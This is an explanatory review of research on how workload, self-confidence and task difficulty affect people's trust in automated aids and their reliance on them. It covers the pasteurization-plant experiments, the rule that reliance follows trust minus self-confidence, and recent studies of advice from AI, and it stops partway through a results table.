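# How workload, self-confidence and task context affect trust in automation and reliance on it

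## Trust, reliance and the situation

Automation is technology that selects data, makes decisions or controls a process for a person, such as an autopilot, a collision alarm or a program that recommends a diagnosis. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have measured trust in automation since the 1980s, largely because operators so often use it badly. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when a navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. The quality of the system explains part of such behaviour, and situational factors explain another part. These are conditions of the operator or the environment, such as workload,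 haste, mood or self-doubt, that can vary while the system stays the same.

How much people use automation may not reflect how much they trust it, because the situation also affects use. Suppose two pilots fly with the same autopilot. The captain distrusts it but engages it during a busy approach because she needs both hands for other things. The first officer trusts it completely but switches it off on a clear afternoon to practice flying by hand. A researcher with only the flight data would see that the captain used the autopilot heavily and the first officer didn't use it, and might well conclude that the captain trusts it more.

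### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or another person, will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. An operator who knew exactly what the machine would do, or who had nothing to lose if it failed, would not need trust. Earlier authors had defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to take a risk, or as the risky act itself. Lee and See organise these definitions using a scheme from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See warn that researchers who treat trust as behaviour risk confusing its effects with those of workload, self-confidence and situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what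 is going on), which can also change what an operator does.

Reliance means switching automation on, leaving it on, or acting on its output. It comes in degrees, since an operator may use only some of a system's modes. Compliance is the part of reliance that involves following an alert, prompt or recommendation. Some researchers use the words more narrowly. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) adopts Joachim Meyer's distinction, in which "reliance" is what operators do while an alarm is silent and "compliance" is what they do when it sounds. The distinction is useful because different faults damage each response. Patton (2023) explains in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* that frequent false alarms make people slow to respond to the next alarm, while missed events make them less willing to take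 silence as a sign that all is well. Patton calls the two together "dependence". Reliance in the broad sense includes both, and it also applies to systems that give no alerts, such as a car that steers itself.

Monitoring means checking the automation, or the raw data behind it. People who rely on a system often monitor it less. *How Can I Trust You?*, a paper on automated driving, treats keeping the system active and watching the road less as parts of reliance. But a person can do the first without the second. For example, a pilot may leave the autopilot engaged and watch everything it does.

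Trust is an attitude and can't be observed directly, so researchers usually ask participants to rate it, either with a single question or with a questionnaire such as the Checklist for Trust (Jian and colleagues, 2000). *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of the available methods, criticizes common practice. Newcomers to the field tend to write their own scales without validating them, and an occasional rating reduces trust to a single number even though trust shifts during a session. Physiological measures avoid some of the problems with questionnaires but have other weaknesses.

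Reliance is easier to record than trust. An experimenter can log how long a system stays on, how often the operator calls it up, or what share of its recommendations the operator accepts. However, a person who accepts a recommendation may have reached the same answer alone. Many experimenters therefore have participants answer first, then show them the advice and let them change their answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions and found that 20 used a sequential procedure of this general kind. Experimenters usually measure compliance by whether and how fast people respond to an alert. To measure monitoring, they use eye trackers to record how often and how long people look at the automation or at the data it works from.

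Logs of everyday use have the same limitation as the flight data. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with language models, acknowledges that the records show what users write next but not most of their private beliefs. Patton reviewed the studies that measured both trust and reliance and concluded that the two are too weakly related for either to serve as a measure of the other, although researchers often use them that way.

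Outside the laboratory too, people's reliance on a source of help does not always match their stated trust in it. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) rated human experts above AI systems on competence and reliability, yet said they avoided the experts and turned to the AI, which was always available and would not judge them. Most of the railway signallers in *Understanding Is Key* thought their automatic route-setting system less competent than themselves, and they strongly disagreed that it worked well when traffic was disrupted, but they did not fully disable it. The signallers may, however, have learned when the system deserved trust and left it running for those occasions, in which case they were not relying on it without trust.

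### The three layers of trust

Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 experiments from 101 papers published from 2002 to 2013 in *Trust in automation*, which has the same title as Lee and See's earlier review. They sorted the sources of variation in trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation in general, and is shaped by culture, age, gender and personality. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the particular system, at first from its reputation or from similar systems, and later from watching it perform. Situational trust is a person's trust in a system in a specific situation at a specific time. The layers predate the review. *Trust in automated vehicles* credits them first to Marsh and Dibben, and says that factors such as overtaking, weather and light can alter a driver's situational trust.

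Hoff and Bashir divide the situational layer into factors inside and outside the operator. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, list four internal factors: self-confidence, expertise in the domain, mood and attentional capacity. Self-confidence here means a person's belief that they can do the task without the automation. Attentional capacity is how much attention the person has to spare. These factors are supposed to be more changeable than the traits behind dispositional trust. That is clearly true of mood, but less clearly true of expertise, which takes years to build.

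McGrath and colleagues list task difficulty, workload and the level of risk as external factors. Workload is the mental resources a task requires relative to those the person has, so the same task can be a heavy workload for a novice and a very light one for an expert. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (Borg, 2024), a paper on tools that rewrite software, adds the type of system and its complexity. Those two don't fit well in a list of situational factors, because neither can change while the system stays the same. Organizational setting is also an external factor, although both summaries omit it. It includes what managers and colleagues expect and who is held responsible for a mistake. Lee and See's earlier model included organizational structure, reputation and gossip.

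Researchers still build questionnaires from this layer. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) based two questions on the external factors in Hoff and Bashir's model. Participants rated driving scenarios from 0 to 10 on the risk of harm and the difficulty of the driving.

The term "situational trust" assumes that these conditions change trust, but not all of the experiments behind the term test that. Hoff and Bashir included a study in their review if it related some other variable to trust or to "a trust-related behavior", so an experiment in which busy people used an aid more could qualify without collecting any trust ratings. Lee and See list workload and self-confidence among the influences on behaviour that researchers should distinguish from trust. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) confuses the two when it illustrates situational trust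 with an operator under very high workload who relies on an automated assistant without trusting it. As in the example of the captain on her busy approach, the operator's trust has not changed.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, are also inconclusive. According to McGrath and colleagues, Hancock and colleagues found in 2011 that human and environmental factors had minimal influence on trust in robots, and that the robots' own characteristics mattered far more. In 2021, Kaplan and colleagues found that both human and environmental factors predicted trust in AI, with expertise and risk among the stronger predictors. Each category combines situational factors with others, such as gender or how long a team has existed, so a result for the whole category is weak evidence about workload or mood in particular.

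### Conditions that change reliance only

Hoff and Bashir's model includes a separate group of situational factors that affect reliance but are not directly related to trust, such as time constraints, the effort of engaging the system and the alternatives to using it. In Borg's version of the diagram, these factors affect both the strategy people bring to a system before they start and their reliance once they are working with it.

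Lee and See describe operators who trust a system and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, and others for whom engaging it takes more effort than it is worth. For example, an autopilot that needs a dozen settings may be worth setting up for a six-hour flight but not for a ten-minute one. Alternatives also matter, because a person may choose automation they think is poor when every other option is worse, or turn down automation they think is good because a colleague is free to help.

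The line between this group and the situational layer is less clear. In the model, workload influences trust, but the captain's workload affects her by removing an alternative, since she cannot fly manually with both hands busy. Conversely, time constraints could affect trust as well as reliance. A hurried operator has less chance to check the system's output, may notice fewer of its errors, and may come to think better of it. Researchers need to test each condition to find out whether it affects trust or only reliance, because its place in a diagram does not establish this.

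### Three causal patterns

A condition can alter reliance in three ways. In mediation, the condition changes trust, which in turn changes reliance. In a direct effect, it changes reliance without changing trust. In moderation, it changes how strongly trust predicts reliance.

The invented figures below show how the patterns differ. Suppose operators rate their trust in an aid on a seven-point scale. Under low workload, half rate it 3 and half rate it 5. The experimenter then raises the workload.

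| Condition | Mean trust | Use by operators who rate trust at 3 | Use by operators who rate trust at 5 | Use overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low load | 4.0 | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| High load, mediation | 4.5 | 30% | 70% | 60% |
| High load, direct effect | 4.0 | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| High load, moderation | 4.0 | 55% | 65% | 60% |

Overall use rises from 50% to 60% in all three cases, so an experimenter who recorded only use could not tell them apart. Under mediation, some operators have come to trust the aid more, but operators at each level of trust use it as often as before. Three quarters now rate it at 5 and use it 70% of the time, while the rest use it 30% of the time, which gives 60% overall. Under the direct effect, the ratings have not changed and everyone uses the aid ten percentage points more. Under moderation, the mean rating has not changed, but the gap in use between distrustful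 and trusting operators has shrunk from 40 points to 10, because load pushes the distrustful ones into using the aid whatever they think of it. Moderation can also occur without changing overall use. Had the two groups used the aid 45% and 55% of the time, overall use would have stayed at 50% and the load would have seemed to have no effect.

Real conditions can combine these patterns. *Missing Pieces* (2024) illustrates one of them, a direct effect, in a study of gig drivers who had a tool that estimated their earnings. With the trust score held constant in the statistical model, mean reliance was 0.625 when drivers perceived the estimates as accurate and 0.411 when they did not (p = 0.003). The model fitted better without the trust score. However, perceived accuracy is a judgement about the tool, so it is not a situational factor.

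*Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) compared drivers who did a second task while the car drove. Trust strongly predicted how well they did that task when their situation awareness was high, but hardly at all when it was low (β = 3.83 for the interaction, p < .001). Performance on a second task is at best an indirect sign of reliance.

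Hoff and Bashir also identified environmental conditions that may strengthen or weaken the link between trust and reliance. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) lists the complexity of the situation, its novelty, the operator's freedom to decide, and whether the operator can compare automated with manual performance. For example, if an airline required the autopilot on every approach, pilots would have no freedom to decide. Those who trusted the autopilot would use it no more than those who did not, so trust would not predict reliance.

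### What an experiment must measure

To fill in such a table, an experimenter has to measure trust and reliance in the same people at every level of the condition and keep the system's reliability constant. Patton's second experiment varied the difficulty of a ship-identification task over four levels and found that use of the aid differed between the easiest and hardest levels. But participants rated their trust only at the end, so the ratings could not show whether trust had changed with difficulty.

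A study of workload and trust has to keep the aid's reliability constant, because conditions that make a task harder for the operator often make it harder for the machine too. If an aid makes more mistakes with twenty aircraft on the screen than with five, trust will fall as traffic grows, but this is a change in learned trust caused by the errors. Thomas Sheridan, an early writer on trust in automation, suggested in 1989 that depending on a system also raises trust in it, since people want to trust what they depend on. It is therefore safer to collect trust ratings before each block of trials, because a rating given after a long period of use may be a result of reliance.

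A finding of "no significant change" in trust is weak support for a direct effect of workload on reliance if only a handful of people took part, because such a small sample could miss a real change. The estimate has to be precise enough to rule out a change that would matter. Testing moderation requires even more participants, with a wide spread of trust among them, because the experimenter is comparing slopes rather than averages. Mediation is the hardest of the three to establish. Experimenters can assign workload at random, but they usually only measure trust, and something else, such as low self-confidence, may lead the same people to rate the aid highly and use it often. A stronger design would also change trust independently, for instance by giving some participants a better account of the aid's past record while the aid performed the same for everyone.

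## Self-confidence in doing the task without help

When operators can switch automation on or off, their choice depends on both their opinion of the automation and their self-confidence, which is their belief that they can do the task without it. A driver who thinks the parking assistant is mediocre may still use it if they think their own parking is worse.

### Self-confidence, skill and certainty

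People can misjudge their own skill. Patton describes an experiment by Riley (1995) in which people's self-confidence influenced how much they used automation, although it was a poor guide to their competence. How well they did the task by hand did not predict how much they used the automation.

General self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can cope with most situations in life. It is broader than self-confidence in a particular task, so a surgeon with high general self-efficacy may still doubt that they can read an unfamiliar kind of scan. General self-efficacy also changes slowly, so it belongs with the lasting traits behind dispositional trust, whereas self-confidence in a particular task can change within an afternoon, for instance after a run of mistakes.

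Confidence in a single answer is narrower than confidence in the task as a whole. A radiologist may be sure of their skill with chest X-rays but unsure about a particular one. Experimenters have used "confidence" for both, asking about the whole task in some studies and a single answer in others, so their results are not always about the same thing.

### The pasteurization plant

The idea that people weigh trust against self-confidence comes largely from experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant. Lee (1992) reported four of them in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, and Lee and his supervisor, Neville Moray, published papers on the work in 1992 and 1994. Participants ran a semi-automatic plant that had to heat a liquid enough to kill microbes without spoiling it, which required balancing flow and heat. They could leave the plant's three automatic controllers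 to work or take over by hand. Over a long series of trials, participants rated their trust in the controllers and their self-confidence in manual control, while the experimenters recorded how they divided the work between themselves and the controllers.

In the first experiment, both transient and continuous faults in the plant affected trust for several trials. Trust rose while the plant ran well, fell sharply after a fault and then recovered. Lee and Moray described this pattern with a time-series model in which trust on one trial depends partly on trust on the previous trial. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) cites this work for the finding that a failure changes trust much more than a success does. These findings concern learned trust, because the plant's performance had changed.

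Trust only partly explained how the operators responded to faults. From these responses, Lee and Moray proposed that the choice between automatic and manual control depends on both trust and self-confidence. An operator who has little confidence in their manual control may keep using the automation even if their trust in it falls somewhat.

### Trust minus self-confidence

The rule can be written with T for the trust rating, SC for the self-confidence rating and D for the difference:

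D = T − SC

The operator uses automatic control when D is above zero and manual control when D is below zero.

Suppose an operator rates her trust in the controller and her self-confidence on a ten-point scale, and D is trust minus self-confidence. She starts with trust at 7 and self-confidence at 5, so D is +2 and she leaves the controller on. A fault then cuts her trust to 4, so D falls to −1 and she takes over by hand. Some days later, the controller has worked well again and her trust is back to 6, but practice has raised her self-confidence to 7, so D is still −1 and she keeps working by hand. A trust rating of 6 would have been enough for her to use the controller on the first day, so trust alone cannot explain why she doesn't use it now.

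People do not switch as cleanly as this. In the second experiment Lee predicted the use of the controllers with a time-series model that combined trust and self-confidence with each operator's individual bias for or against automatic control. A simplified model of this kind is:

U(t) = a × U(t − 1) + b × D(t) + c

Here U(t) is the percentage of trial t that the operator spends in automatic control, U(t − 1) is the percentage for the previous trial, and c is the individual bias. With the invented values a = 0.5, b = 10 and c = 20, an operator whose D is +2 and who has been using automatic control 80% of the time will stay at 80%, since 40 + 20 + 20 = 80. If a fault lowers D to −1, use drops to 50% on the next trial, then 35%, then 27.5%, and eventually settles at 20%. Under the simple rule, it would have dropped to zero immediately. A second operator with the same ratings but a bias of 30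 would settle at 40%.

Lee's model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. That is a very good fit for a model of human behaviour, but trust and self-confidence do not account for all of it. Part comes from the individual biases, and part may come from habit, because what people did a few minutes ago usually predicts what they will do next. A third experiment reproduced the result under different fault conditions. It also showed that the individual biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation, so both disposition and situation affected their use of automation. In the fourth experiment, operators monitored the automation they distrusted more often.

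The subtraction treats a 6 for trust as equal to a 6 for self-confidence, but people may not use the two scales the same way. Zero may therefore be the wrong dividing line, even if D is a good predictor.

### What moves each rating

Trust and self-confidence can change separately, which is why it is useful to subtract one from the other. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) varied the reliability of automation in a simulation based on a heat exchanger. Patton reports that reliability affected trust but not self-confidence. Operators were more self-confident if they had done the task by hand before using the automation than if they had started with the automation.

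Self-confidence in doing a task without help can still change with the quality of the aid. Wiegmann and colleagues (2001) found that self-confidence rose when a diagnostic aid became more reliable and fell when it became less reliable. Chong and colleagues (2022) also found that a worse aid lowered self-confidence. People may take some of the credit for good results they get with a good aid, and some of the blame for bad results they get with a bad one.

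In De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis (2003), participants planned routes and could choose to hand the job to an automated planner. They used the planner more when it was more reliable and when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, so the rule also held for a task quite unlike factory work. As in Riley's experiment, actual skill did not affect reliance in the way one would hope. Participants who had planned badly by hand were no more likely to use the planner than those who had planned well.

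### A test with a larger sample

Patton thought the early evidence for the rule was weak in places, because several of the experiments were small or changed many things at once. Experiment 1 of the dissertation was meant to fix this. In it, 155 undergraduates, five of whom Patton excluded, did two tasks at once in a simulated warehouse. On one half of the screen, a truck filled with packages over 19 to 29 seconds, and the participant then had three seconds to dispatch it by clicking a button. On the other half, participants had four seconds to match a string of letters with one of four options. The automation helped only with the trucks. It showed the word "dispatch" in large red letters when a truck was full, but the participant still had to click the button. It was 86% reliable, with one missed truck and one false alarm in 15 trials.

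Patton made the concurrent letter-matching task easy by using letters that look different, or hard by using letters that look alike, such as O, Q and C. At each difficulty level, participants did one block with the alert and one without it, then chose whether to use the alert in a third. After the third block, they rated their trust and self-confidence from 1 to 10. The self-confidence question was about dispatching trucks by hand.

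| Measure | Easy letters | Hard letters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings matched | 93% | 81% | p < .001 |
| Trucks dispatched in time | 63% | 57% | p < .001 |
| Rated workload (1–5) | 3.33 | 3.55 | p < .001 |
| Trust (1–10) | 5.49 | 5.35 | p = .07 |
| Self-confidence (1–10) | 6.55 | 6.33 | p = .11 |

The harder letters made people worse at both tasks but hardly changed their opinion of themselves or of the alert. They also didn't lead people to turn the alert on more. The shares who used it at the two difficulty levels, 60% and 55%, did not differ significantly (p = .26). Patton attributes this to people not noticing how much worse they had become, and so seeing no new need for help. The added difficulty may also have been too slight to change anyone's mind, since it was in the letters while the help was with the trucks, and rated workload rose by less than a quarter of a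 point. In the ship-identification experiment that followed, Patton made the automated task itself harder, and in a third experiment tried to change only how hard it seemed.

Participants who never turned on the alert trusted it less than everybody else did, but those who turned it on once trusted it about as much as those who did so twice. Self-confidence was highest among people who never used the alert, lower among those who used it once, and lowest among those who used it both times. The gap between trust and self-confidence separated the groups most clearly, and people who never used the alert had far more self-confidence than trust.

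This is good evidence that D is correlated with use, but weaker evidence that D causes it. Patton collected the ratings after participants made their choice, to avoid prompting them to think about trust beforehand, so the ratings may partly be a result of use. The averages also don't fit well with a dividing line at D = 0, because participants rated their self-confidence about one point above their trust, yet more than half of them turned the alert on.

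The order of the blocks had an effect that D cannot explain. People who did the task by hand before using the alert chose the alert more often than people who began with it (p = .04). Patton had predicted the opposite. Working by hand first should have reduced use if it raised self-confidence, as it did for Moray and colleagues. But the gap between self-confidence and trust was nearly the same in the two groups (1.00 and 1.03 points), so block order seems to have affected reliance directly. Patton suggests that people who have struggled through a block alone see more clearly how the alert helps them.

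### Using an aid that one thinks is worse

People often take a middle ground that the strict rule does not allow. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) gave 80 students a quality-control task. The students judged from the length of pictured bars whether each product was faulty or intact, winning ten points for a right answer and losing ten for a wrong one. They did 60 trials alone and then, after training, 200 with an aid that recommended "sort out" or "pass". The aid was right 90% of the time for half of the students and 70% for the other half. The experimenters had adjusted the bars so that a person's unaided accuracy would fall roughly between those two figures.

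Students with the worse aid used it to some extent, when under the rule they should have ignored it. Those with the better aid should have followed it but used it too little. Reliance was positively related to trust but not to self-confidence. Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that people do not decide whether to rely on an aid by comparing their trust in it with their self-confidence. They suspect that people treat the aid as a teammate whose opinion should count in the decision, without settling who is responsible for what.

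Patton attributes the result to individual differences and still considers the rule a useful, if imperfect, predictor. A difference between the two tasks may also matter. The pasteurization operators had to hand over control or keep it, whereas the students saw the aid's opinion on every trial and could give it as much weight as they liked. Using the worse aid a little was therefore not obviously a mistake for the students. When a bar's length leaves the inspector at fifty-fifty, the inspector should follow advice that is right 70% of the time, even if the inspector is right 80% of the time overall, as long as the aid's errors are unrelated to the inspector's own. The failure to find a link with self-confidence also calls for some caution, since it rests on a single five-point question and only 20 people in each group.

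Self-confidence may also change how strongly trust affects reliance, a pattern called moderation. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023) let participants choose whether to have automated help with a tracking task. Among people with high self-confidence, those who trusted the automation more were more likely to use it. The link was weaker among people with low self-confidence. This finding may still fit the subtraction rule. If self-confidence is 2 out of 10, almost any level of trust exceeds it, so nearly everyone uses the automation and differences in trust predict little about who does. If self-confidence is 6, a person whose trust is 7 would use the automation, while a person whose trust is 5 would do the task without it.

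### When the aid gets better or worse

After the pasteurization study, in which faults came and went, researchers at Dalhousie University studied aids whose reliability changes gradually. In the first version of their experiment, 98 people judged whether a briefly shown image was mostly blue or mostly orange, in a ratio of 51 to 49, with help from an automated recommendation. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the recommendation's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants rated their trust and self-confidence every ten trials.

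Trust fell in both groups, even in the one whose aid was improving. It rose only in a second experiment in which the aid started at 70%. More confident people's trust ratings followed the aid's reliability more closely. The researchers suggest that people who feel able to do the task also feel able to judge the machine's attempts at it. Here self-confidence is linked with trust itself, not only with the decision to use the aid. But the researchers did not manipulate self-confidence, so more attentive participants might simply have been both more confident and quicker to notice errors.

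Participants in that experiment were not told whether their answers were right. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, repeated the design with 80 people who saw the correct answer after every trial. They expected trust to follow reliability and self-confidence to settle after some early adjustment, but neither rating changed across the blocks. The group that began with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout, even at the end, when it was no better than chance. Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's, which suggests they kept following it. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* also reports no change in either rating as reliability varied (p = .29 for trust and p = .99 for self-confidence across blocks).

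These results are consistent with Moray, Inagaki and Itoh's conclusion that self-confidence does not depend much on how good the machine is. They fit less well with the idea that people keep adjusting both ratings as they learn. Judging between 51% blue and 49% blue may be so close to guessing that people stop reassessing their skill at it.

### Asking an AI for advice

People decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot, as with the pasteurization controllers. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people in the United States to plan four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. Before each plan, participants rated their confidence in planning the event and their confidence in the AI, each from 1 to 7. They could then press a button to see a plan that GPT-4 had written in advance, which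 was the same for every participant.

Participants asked for the AI's help on 81% of occasions. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking by about five (coefficient 1.64), and the same increase in self-confidence divided them by about five (coefficient −1.68), with no interaction between the two. These nearly equal and opposite effects fit well with Lee and Moray's idea that people act on the difference between the two kinds of confidence, even though this study came three decades later and used a very different machine. The ratings were better timed than in Patton's experiment because participants gave them before making their choice. However, participants were not assigned their level of confidence, so some other trait could explain both the ratings and the requests.

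Once participants could see the AI's advice, their confidence mattered much less. Colombatto and colleagues measured reliance by how similar each participant's plan was to the AI's, on a scale from 0 to 1. One standard deviation of extra self-confidence lowered the similarity by only 0.03. More than half of the plans written with advice were over 80% similar to it. The experimenters had removed one important step from each AI plan. Only 15% of the people who took the advice included that step, compared with 30% of those who planned alone, and neither kind of confidence predicted who would include it.

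Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied confidence in individual answers. Twenty-seven master's students inferred the missing panel in visual puzzles. They gave an answer, rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. In an exploratory analysis of the 206 trials on which the student and the AI disagreed, students adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their initial confidence was lowest and 35.9% when it was highest. The odds of switching fell by about 42% with each additional point of confidence (95% confidence interval 25% to 55%).

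This steep decline persisted when Cohen and colleagues accounted for whether the student and the AI had been right. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the study had so few participants and the analysis was devised after the fact. The result also supports the older findings about self-confidence only indirectly, because the study concerns certainty about one puzzle, and a student could feel sure of an answer while believing they are bad at such puzzles in general.

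### Misjudging oneself

Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Self-confidence can be calibrated in the same way, to the person's own ability at the task. Someone whose trust is well calibrated but who misjudges their own ability can still choose badly between using the automation and doing the task themselves.

People who know exactly how accurate an aid is can still make the wrong choice about using it if they misjudge their own accuracy. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time and two people know this. The first is right 65% of the time when working alone but believes the figure is 85%, so they work alone and lose 15 percentage points of accuracy. The second is right 90% of the time when working alone but believes the figure is 70%, so they hand the task to the aid and lose 10 points. More information about the aid's track record would not help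 either of them.

Under the rule, a given error in self-confidence does harm only when the person and the aid are close enough in ability for the error to change which one the person thinks is more accurate. The first person in the example overrates themselves by 20 points, which outweighs the aid's 15-point advantage. If they had believed they were right 75% of the time, they would still have been overconfident but would have made the right choice.

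Errors of this size seem to be common. Wiczorek and Meyer's students had about as much confidence in their own decisions as trust in the better aid, although it was clearly better than they were at telling faulty products from intact ones. The students in Cohen and colleagues' study solved 37% of the puzzles alone, with a mean confidence of 3.66 out of 5. They had read that the AI's past accuracy was about 76%, yet their own accuracy after seeing its answers reached only 49.8%. Wiczorek and Meyer, like Patton, cite research showing that people overestimate their performance more on difficult tasks than on easy ones, so self-confidence may be least accurate when help would be most useful.

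High confidence is not an error in itself. Cohen and colleagues point out that a person who resists an AI's advice does well when the advice is wrong and badly when it is right. People's confidence therefore needs to be higher when they are correct than when they are mistaken.

Telling people how they are doing has had mixed results as a remedy. Wiczorek and Meyer told half of their students after each decision whether it was correct. These students made better use of the better aid and came to trust it more, but they kept using the worse one. In Holland and Neyedli's experiment, self-confidence did not change over 300 trials with feedback.

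### How advice changes self-confidence

Taking advice can change how confident people are. In Colombatto and colleagues' first study, participants rated their confidence again after each plan. Those who had declined the advice gained more self-confidence than those who had asked for it, while those who had asked gained more confidence in the AI. But participants chose whether to ask for advice, and people who choose to plan alone may tend to be more pleased with their work anyway.

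The second study removed this problem by randomly assigning 300 people to receive the advice or not. Those who received it ended up more confident in both the AI and themselves, and because the assignment was random, the advice must have caused the difference. Colombatto and colleagues cite studies with similar results, in which people who looked up facts online overrated their own knowledge. The added confidence may not reflect greater skill. In the first study, plans written with advice covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for plans written alone, but the AI wrote much of the text in the advised plans. Among people who took the advice, the more self-confident ones produced slightly less complete plans.

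This may not be a rise in self-confidence in the strict sense, because of how the question was worded. In the first study, participants rated how confident they had been "in planning this event". Someone who had just planned it with an AI's help could truthfully give a high rating and still doubt that they could do it alone. Asking how confident they were about planning the next event without AI would settle the point. If advice does raise people's confidence in working alone, the subtraction rule implies that they should ask for help less often the next time. But the same advice also raises their confidence in the AI, which should make them ask more often.

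## Difficulty of the automated task

Experiments have only sometimes found that people use automation more as the task gets harder. Such an increase would make sense, because people who find a task easy have little need for help with it. Difficulty here means the difficulty of the task that the automation helps with. When an autopilot is flying the landing, for example, a strong crosswind makes the automated task harder, whereas a busy radio adds demand from a concurrent task.

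Researchers measure difficulty in three ways. Objective difficulty is a feature of the task, such as the number of objects to watch or the average score of the people who attempt it. Perceived difficulty is how hard a person thinks the task is. Unaided accuracy is how often a person gets the task right without help, so it depends on skill as well as on the task. A chess problem that few club players can solve is objectively hard for them, but a player who overlooks the hidden difficulty may think the problem is easy and get it wrong.

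Perceived difficulty can differ from the other two because people judge a task partly by how it looks. Patton cites work by Vangsness and Young (2019) on cues visible when a task begins, such as the number of objects on a screen. Horrey and colleagues (2009) found that drivers performed worse when doing a second task, but rated driving with it as no harder than driving alone. *Perceptions of Difficulty in an Automation-Supported Task*, a 2025 conference paper, links such errors to poor choices about when to turn automation on.

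### Early experiments

The early experiments on discretionary automation, which the operator may switch on or off, found no effect of task difficulty on its use. Riley, in *Issues Associated with Operator Use of Automation*, examined how pilots decide whether to use automation and what influences them. According to Patton, Riley's participants did not use automation more when the task was harder, but Riley varied many things at once. Harris and colleagues (1995) also found no effect, but had only ten participants.

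This is weak evidence that difficulty does not matter. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley wrote that trust, mental workload and risk can all influence the use of automation, but that use is hard to predict because such factors interact and people differ widely. Both problems make it easy for a small experiment to miss a real effect.

Experiments with aids that are always present have more often found that people rely on them more as the task gets harder. Patton cites four such studies from 2004 to 2011 and two from 2022 that found the opposite. Some of these studies changed the difficulty of a concurrent task instead of the automated one. Patton therefore ran two experiments on discretionary automation in which only the automated task became harder.

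### Finding the hostile ship

In Patton's second experiment, 50 people recruited online steered a ship around a screen with 5, 10, 15 or 20 other ships on it. The other ships moved whenever the participant did. One of them was hostile and either hunted the participant's ship by closing in on it or shadowed it by copying its moves. The rest patrolled in rectangles or headed for the place where the participant had started. After 6 to 35 moves, the participant had to say which ship was hostile and whether it was hunting or shadowing, and then learned whether the answer was right.

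The aid used two machine-learning models to classify the ships' movements. It outlined a ship in yellow if it was at least 50% confident that the ship was hostile, and in red if at least 75% confident. Sometimes it outlined several ships. Participants did 16 trials alone and 16 with the aid. In the last eight trials, the aid was off unless they turned it on.

| Number of other ships | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid | Trials on which people chose the aid |
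|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36% | 54% | 52% |
| 10 | 28% | 39% | 55% |
| 15 | 26% | 43% | 59% |
| 20 | 16% | 35% | 63% |

Use rose at every step, but the test across all four levels was not significant (p = .13). Patton then compared only the two extremes and found a significant difference (p = .03). Four levels give six possible pairs, so one result at p = .03 is not strong evidence, although the extremes were the natural pair to choose. Each person made only two choices at each level, so the percentages are noisy. If the true effect is this small, a ten-person experiment like that of Harris and colleagues would have had little more than a one-in-ten chance of detecting it. Patton also reports overall use of 67%, which cannot be the average of the four percentages in the table.

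People who did badly on their own were no more likely to choose the aid than people who did well (r = .007). Use of the aid was only weakly related to how much it had improved a person's accuracy (r = .20). Participants knew whether each answer was right, but to learn how much the aid helped, they would have had to track two success rates over 32 trials. Patton suggests the task left them little capacity for this.

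### Two, 15 and 28 ships

In the third experiment, Patton collected ratings of trust and self-confidence after each block in which participants could choose to use the aid, instead of only at the end, and widened the range of difficulty. The analysis covered 86 people, who did the same task with the same aid. One group had trials with 2 ships and then 15, and the other had trials with 28 ships and then 15. Each group did both of its levels without the aid and with it, in either order, and then with a free choice of whether to use it.

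Overall, people chose the aid on 45% of trials with 2 ships, 78% with 15 and 83% with 28. The rise from 2 to 15 ships was large (p < .001), but the rise from 15 to 28 was not significant (p = .38). The table below gives the results for each group, with trust and self-confidence on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | First group: 2 ships | First group: 15 ships | Second group: 28 ships | Second group: 15 ships |
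|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the aid | 45% | 70% | 83% | 83% |
| Trust | 3.20 | 3.21 | 3.49 | 3.34 |
| Self-confidence | 3.31 | 2.43 | 2.17 | 2.31 |
| Trust minus self-confidence | −0.11 | 0.78 | 1.18 | 1.16 |

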